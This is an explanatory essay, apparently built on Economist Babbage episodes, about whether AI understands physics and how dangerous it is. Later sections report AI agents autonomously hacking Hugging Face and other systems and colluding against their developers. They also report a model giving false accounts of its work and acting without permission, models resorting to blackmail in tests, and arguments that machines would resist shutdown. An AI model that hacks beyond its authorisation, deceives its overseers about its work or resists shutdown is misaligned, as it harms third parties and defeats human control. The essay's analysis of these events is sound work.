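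He also claimed that a chess computer would "fall down completely" if someone put a few squares out of bounds, while a person would adapt. That was a reasonable criticism of programs built for a single game, but it is much weaker against current models, which can often cope with changed rules. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 43 problems about what follows when a condition in a physics theory changes. The best of five models solved 74% of these without outside help, and the worst solved 19%. The models still made conceptual errors, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't reason about a world different from the one in its data. Cukier's point about choosing what matters has held up better.

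### Is performance evidence of understanding?

Mitchell is cautious mainly because AI systems can get answers right by picking up on unintended cues, as a horse called Clever Hans did in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that he failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was reading unconscious signals in people's faces. Mitchell describes an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams even when researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave the answers away.

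She calls this performance without competence, and compares it to that of a student who has memorised a solution but can't solve a slightly different problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to running that test in physics. It uses 50 unpublished calculations from experts, who often made them by changing something in a recent paper. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less.

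OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right for an average of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then the experts found errors in their own solutions. Without web search, the model still got 46 right.

One problem required redoing, in four dimensions of spacetime, a calculation that physicists had published for five. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas, as Mitchell's student would. Astra answered correctly, which is good evidence that the best models can apply the principles of theoretical physics and don't just repeat solutions.

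The evidence is limited because Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, ran each model once under each condition, and chose problems that physicists could solve by adapting known methods. They think today's agents lack "taste" because, when asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. This is close to Cukier's point about constraints, but the researchers base it on their own experience and did not measure it.

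Mitchell calls it creative when a model solves an old mathematical problem by combining two fields, as one did with the unit distance problem, a question about points in the plane. But she says nobody knows how many wrong paths the model tried or how it recognised the right one. She also doubts that understanding is a single thing. She says a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it.

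A more decisive experiment would use new problems for which a familiar shortcut and the underlying principle give different answers. The models would also have to explain the principle, find a planted mistake and predict what happens when a condition changes. If they matched experts on all these tasks, the Clever Hans explanation would no longer be plausible for that subject. Mitchell's suspicion would be right if the models' scores fell sharply and the experts' did not. Easier tests would not settle the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are close to the top score on leading physics benchmarks and that some of the evaluations are broken. No score will persuade people who think understanding requires a body or conscious experience, because they define the word differently.

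### Can text alone teach physics?

Being able to do physics calculations is different from knowing how to handle objects. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can win mathematics contests but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Radiolab (2025) reported similar failures when researchers gave AI agents tests designed for animals. Stephen Cave said the agents struggled with gravity and handling objects, and lacked the common sense of a mouse.

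*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a newer test by Artificial Analysis, had LLMs control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so memorising the practice scenes would not have been enough.

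Progress on robot-control tests has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five benchmarks and counts a task as reliable if the best system at the time succeeds in at least 80% of attempts. In August 2026 a quarter of the tasks met that standard, and by November 43% did. LLMs now rank first and second in Playground's wider index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. That is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can't deal with the physical world at all. But even the best system is unreliable on more than half of the tasks in those benchmarks, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

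Some of the failures are the kind LeCun would expect. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports that in RoboColiseum, another simulated test, four leading LLMs beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space. All four were worse than the best specialised system at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after a hint to hold the handles.

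It is also uncertain how much of the physical skill belongs to the LLM. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. Understanding the physical world includes knowing where to go and what to lift, but also keeping one's balance, which the controller did in those trials.

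None of these experiments tests text alone, because the leading models have also learned from images. To settle what text alone can teach, researchers would have to train two models of similar size, one only on text and the other on text and video. Both would then use the same robot controller, receive the same sensor readings and attempt unfamiliar tasks after the same amount of practice. If the text-only model kept up, LeCun would be wrong about what language can teach. If it stayed far behind however much text it was trained on, that would support him. His preferred design would still have to beat LLMs in a separate test, on a task such as clearing the table.

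### Consciousness is a separate question

Sentience, the ability to feel, is separate from understanding, since a machine could understand physics without feeling anything. Babbage took up sentience in August 2022, after a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient. In the episode *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?*, Cukier explored how to define sentience and whether AI could attain it.

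Jha returned to artificial minds in September 2026 with "How to read the AI mind", for which he went to Berkeley, California. His guests were Cameron Berg of Reciprocal Research, and Robert Long and Derek Shiller of Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing. The Economist presented the episode mainly as being about safety, and listed digital minds and mechanistic interpretability among its topics. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by directly examining its network's weights and activity.

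A chatbot's own answer is weak evidence of whether it is conscious. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Long said that Anthropic's Claude was prone to describing loneliness between conversations. But the model has no information about when one conversation ends and another begins, and it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing about loneliness. Long suspected that current LLMs were probably not conscious, though he was very uncertain. He also warned against dismissing such reports altogether, because a system that began as a text predictor could still come to have experiences.

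A model's written reasoning has a similar weakness. The computer scientist David Bau told Mounk that this reasoning is worth reading but doesn't fully match what happens inside the network.

Interpretability offers a way around the model's own words. In one common method, researchers record the network's activity while it processes text that expresses a concept, such as calmness, and text that doesn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, in the network's activity. The researchers can then add some of it while the model is working:

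new activity = old activity + strength × v

If the behaviour changes as expected, the direction has a causal role in it. Berg described such a result in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026). In tests, a model resorted to blackmail much less often when Anthropic increased "calmness" inside it, and more often when Anthropic increased "desperation".

This shows that the model has an internal state that works somewhat like desperation, but not that the model feels desperate. A thermostat also has an internal state that controls what it does, and few people think it feels cold. To infer experience from a mechanism, researchers need a theory of which mechanisms produce experience, and there are several competing theories.

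Berg himself uses many theories at once. He gives three leading LLMs descriptions of how a system is built and has them score it against the indicators of consciousness from each theory. The scores imply a probability of consciousness of about 30% for a leading LLM and 46% for a bee. All three LLMs rank the systems in the same order, but they may share biases, and their scores rise when Berg tells them that the system is identical to themselves. The choice of theories also affects the result. The same LLM gets 40–45% when the description includes the software that lets it act as an agent, because agency is a sign of consciousness in some theories.

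## How dangerous is AI? What guests have argued

AI can do harm without being conscious or understanding much. Babbage's guests disagree about which harms to worry about and who should prevent them. Some fear that people will lose control of AI altogether. Others worry more about criminals and hostile states using it, or about damage it is already doing. The heads of AI companies tend to argue that the risks are real but manageable.

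### Tegmark, Bengio and Russell on losing control

In June 2026 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, was the guest on The Economist's *What happens when AI builds itself?*. The episode was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones themselves. In the episode notes, The Economist warned of a rush towards a superintelligence that humans could not understand and possibly could not control, and that might be only a couple of years away.

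The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an advanced enough machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The worry is mostly about speed. Suppose the first generation built by AI takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then

12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 24 months

and any number of generations would fit into two years. No real process could go that far, because training a model takes chips and electricity as well as ideas. If no generation can take less than three months, for example, progress is still fast, but people have some chance to inspect each model before the next one arrives.

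In 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, Tegmark says that intelligence is information processing, and that it doesn't matter whether carbon or silicon does it. If so, the human brain is not an upper limit on intelligence. In the later *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025), he compares superintelligence to an "alien species" that would replace us. His premise is a good reason to think machines could overtake people, but it doesn't explain why they would be hard to control.

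Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. If people have specified the objective badly, the result could be disastrous. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from them. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision is evidence that it was doing something they didn't want.

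Russell and Yoshua Bengio were guests on The Economist's *The promise and peril of AI* (2019), which Kenneth Cukier presented the month Russell's book came out. The 28-minute episode had five named guests and covered safety as one of several challenges, along with privacy, market concentration and explainability.

Russell's main argument has changed little since then, though he now makes it with more urgency. Bengio used to think that human-level AI was probably decades away, but he has said that ChatGPT made him reconsider. In March 2023 he and Russell signed an open letter from Tegmark's institute calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. He later founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that can explain and predict things without pursuing goals. Bengio's worry carries some weight because he helped to invent the technology. But he changed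 his mind because the models had improved so fast, which is not direct evidence that people will lose control of them.

### Suleyman on containment

Mustafa Suleyman's main concern is that powerful AI will spread to people who misuse it. The notes for The Economist's *Mustafa Suleyman on how to prepare for the age of AI*, from September 2023, describe the dangers as disinformation that sways elections and synthetic substances turned into weapons. More hopefully, he also predicted that everyone would have a personal AI assistant and that AI would help researchers with problems such as climate change and famine.

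In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman argues that states and companies must work together to contain AI, which means being able to monitor it, limit it and, if necessary, shut it down. He acknowledges that this will be hard, since useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread. He wants companies to spend much more on safety and accept outside audits. He wants governments to license the most powerful systems, agree treaties, and slow development by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which only a few firms make. He also warns that governments could go too far and build a surveillance state in the name of safety.

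This argument doesn't require machines to have goals of their own, so people who find Tegmark's fears far-fetched can still accept it. Its weak point is enforcement, because control over chips can slow the training of new models but does little about a model that people have already downloaded. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral AI, told Babbage in 2026 about his plan to compete with smaller, more customisable models that people can download. The Economist described the plan as a bet against the race to superintelligence. The plan may well make AI less concentrated in a few firms, but it is hard to combine with strict containment.

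### Li on present harms

The Economist presented its November 2023 interview with Fei-Fei Li as an alternative to a year of talk about extinction. Li wanted people to treat AI as a tool that helps humans rather than replacing them, and to concentrate on disinformation, bias and disruption to jobs. That month she told the Guardian that she was more concerned about risks that are "here and now". She also wanted governments to pay for computing power at universities, so that companies would not be the only ones able to study the largest models.

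The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Companies may well benefit from sounding powerful, but I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement in 1965, long before there was an AI industry to promote. A warning can also be true even if it benefits the companies that give it.

Li is right that present harms need attention, but it is less clear that talk of extinction distracts from them. Outside audits and compulsory incident reports, for example, would help with both present harms and extinction risk. Li's position has also become harder to classify. A group she co-led in 2025 to advise California's governor concluded that AI policy should take account of risks nobody has yet observed.

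### Altman, Nadella and Hassabis on building AI safely

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft appeared in January 2024, when their companies were already selling generative AI. At Davos they discussed subjects including productivity and how to keep AI from becoming an existential risk. Altman usually defends OpenAI's approach by arguing that releasing better models step by step gives society time to adapt and lets developers learn from mistakes while the stakes are low. But he also told American senators in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and he and Demis Hassabis signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

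Altman and Tegmark disagree mainly about whether developers can deal with the dangers of AI as they arise. Releasing models and learning from their failures works well if the early failures are small and easy to see, but a model might be able to hide its failures, or the first serious one might be too large to recover from.

Hassabis's November 2024 interview, in The Economist's *AI for science*, was mostly about benefits. The Economist wrote that AI's most transformational effect would probably be to make science faster and more productive. The emphasis had changed by April 2026, when The Economist published notes for an interview with Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. It described Hassabis as swept into a commercial and geopolitical contest he had never expected, and asked whether he could still build superintelligence safely. If that description is right, the good intentions of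 the people in charge are not enough, because Hassabis had them and ended up in a race anyway.

### The 2026 episodes: tests, wars and a break-in

Babbage's 2026 episodes on the dangers of AI were more about actual events. The March episode with Adam Beaumont and Jade Leung of Britain's AI Security Institute started from a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. The Economist warned that AI could help bad actors cause destruction, and wrote that evidence was building that models were becoming "more capable of deceit".

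Misuse and deception require different tests. Testers can measure misuse by asking a model to help with a cyberattack and seeing how far it gets. Deception is harder to test for, because a deceptive model may behave well only while it is being watched. Interpretability could help if researchers learn to recognise deception inside the network. Beaumont and Leung are more independent than most of the guests because they have no model to sell, although their institute needs companies to give it access.

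Two weeks later Babbage turned to AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine. The Economist noted that people had described the conflict in Iran as the "first AI war", and set out to examine how armies were using the technology. The outside guest, James Lawson, is a director of Helsing, a European defence company that sells military AI. The subject is especially awkward for Suleyman's plan because he wants states to help contain AI, but in these wars states are deploying it, and a system can cause harm even when it works as intended.

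The Economist later called the Hugging Face break-in the first fully autonomous AI hack in its notes for the episode "OpenAI's alarming escape", and added that OpenAI's models had targeted other companies too. The guest, Andrea Miotti, leads a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated.

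In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the multi-day attack among themselves without authorisation. Babbage covered the attack again in "Anatomy of an AI attack", and The Economist wrote that hundreds of agents had "colluded against their makers". It also listed self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control) as a topic, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's agents did it.

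### How close is self-improvement?

Humans were still involved in designing AI in May 2026, but design cycles were getting shorter, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task, which is to speed up the code for training a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

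Claude can also run some research projects. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

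People still seem to be better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic's account gives the second result less space, but that result is the better guide to whether AI could replace a good researcher.

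Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also accepts that the slow parts of a job limit the whole. This is Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does 95% of the work 50 times faster, the whole job goes about 14 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole job would go only 20 times faster, because people would still do the other 5%. The explosion Tegmark fears requires AI to do nearly all of that 5% too, including choosing research directions. But a 14-fold speed-up would still leave governments and safety researchers with very little time.

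The clearest evidence of recursive self-improvement would be a model that chose its own research and trained a better successor than human researchers could with the same computing power. That successor would then have to do the same, faster. If AI wrote a growing share of the code for several years but new models improved no faster than before, the warning of "a couple of years" would have been wrong.

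### Do warning signs in tests predict real harm?

In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed a sceptic about what the year's incidents did and didn't show. There is reason to interpret the incidents cautiously, because testers often put models in strange situations and some of the incidents began with human mistakes. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other systems after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up its test wrongly.

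But people will also make mistakes when they use these models at work, and a model that breaks into a stranger's computer is unsafe even if someone left the connection open by mistake. The attack began in a test, but its target, Hugging Face, was a real company. The incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can do damage outside a test when nobody has asked them to. They are much weaker evidence that the agents want power or would keep pursuing it, which is what the most serious warnings assume.

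Better investigations would help. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. These researchers would also search the training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of it to see whether the behaviour changes. Kaplan's side would have a good case that the problem was local if the behaviour disappeared when one badly designed training exercise was removed, while its recurrence in models with different training would support Russell.

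Finding out whether tests predict harm in general requires data from many models. Developers could publish how often each model deceived people or exceeded its instructions in pre-release tests, and outsiders could compare those rates with what happens in the months after release. But when a company withholds a model because of bad results, nobody finds out what it would have done in ordinary use.

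### Will companies restrain themselves?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the original report to the Wall Street Journal. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

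OpenAI's decision to give up a launch just before its developer conference, when it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, is evidence of restraint. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or after release. Safety before release matters because an unreleased model can still do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

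The cost was probably limited, though, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a new model to sell, and because an assistant that lies about its work is a bad product as well as dangerous.

In August OpenAI paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the pause as possibly the first public case of its kind. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a danger level in its safety policy. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the policy, much of which dated from 2023. On 3 September it released Astra and confirmed, in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), that the model had reached that level, but said it had greatly strengthened the protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)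 reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models in the same week.

The stronger protections may have been enough. But limits don't constrain a company much if it can rewrite them while a product is waiting to be released, and outsiders have little way to tell whether it had a good reason to change them.

AI companies also face pressure to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 after the American government raised concerns about cybersecurity (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). In September Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development (The Irish Times, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).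 The same month, Alex Hern discussed whether a pause was feasible on a sister podcast (The Economist, *The end of the world is AI?*).

Competition makes it difficult to pause AI development, even for companies that want to. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that stopping alone would achieve much less, since another company would take the lead. A joint pause would need inspectors, whose job would be hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

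The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes give up a release, but not whether it would do so when it had much to lose. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that fails a standard published in advance, even after a rival has released a clearly better one. Outside evaluators would have to confirm the failure, and the company would have to stop using the model internally. If several companies did this, Altman's confidence in the builders would seem much more justified. If they loosened their standards whenever a rival pulled ahead, Suleyman would be right that governments have to be involved.
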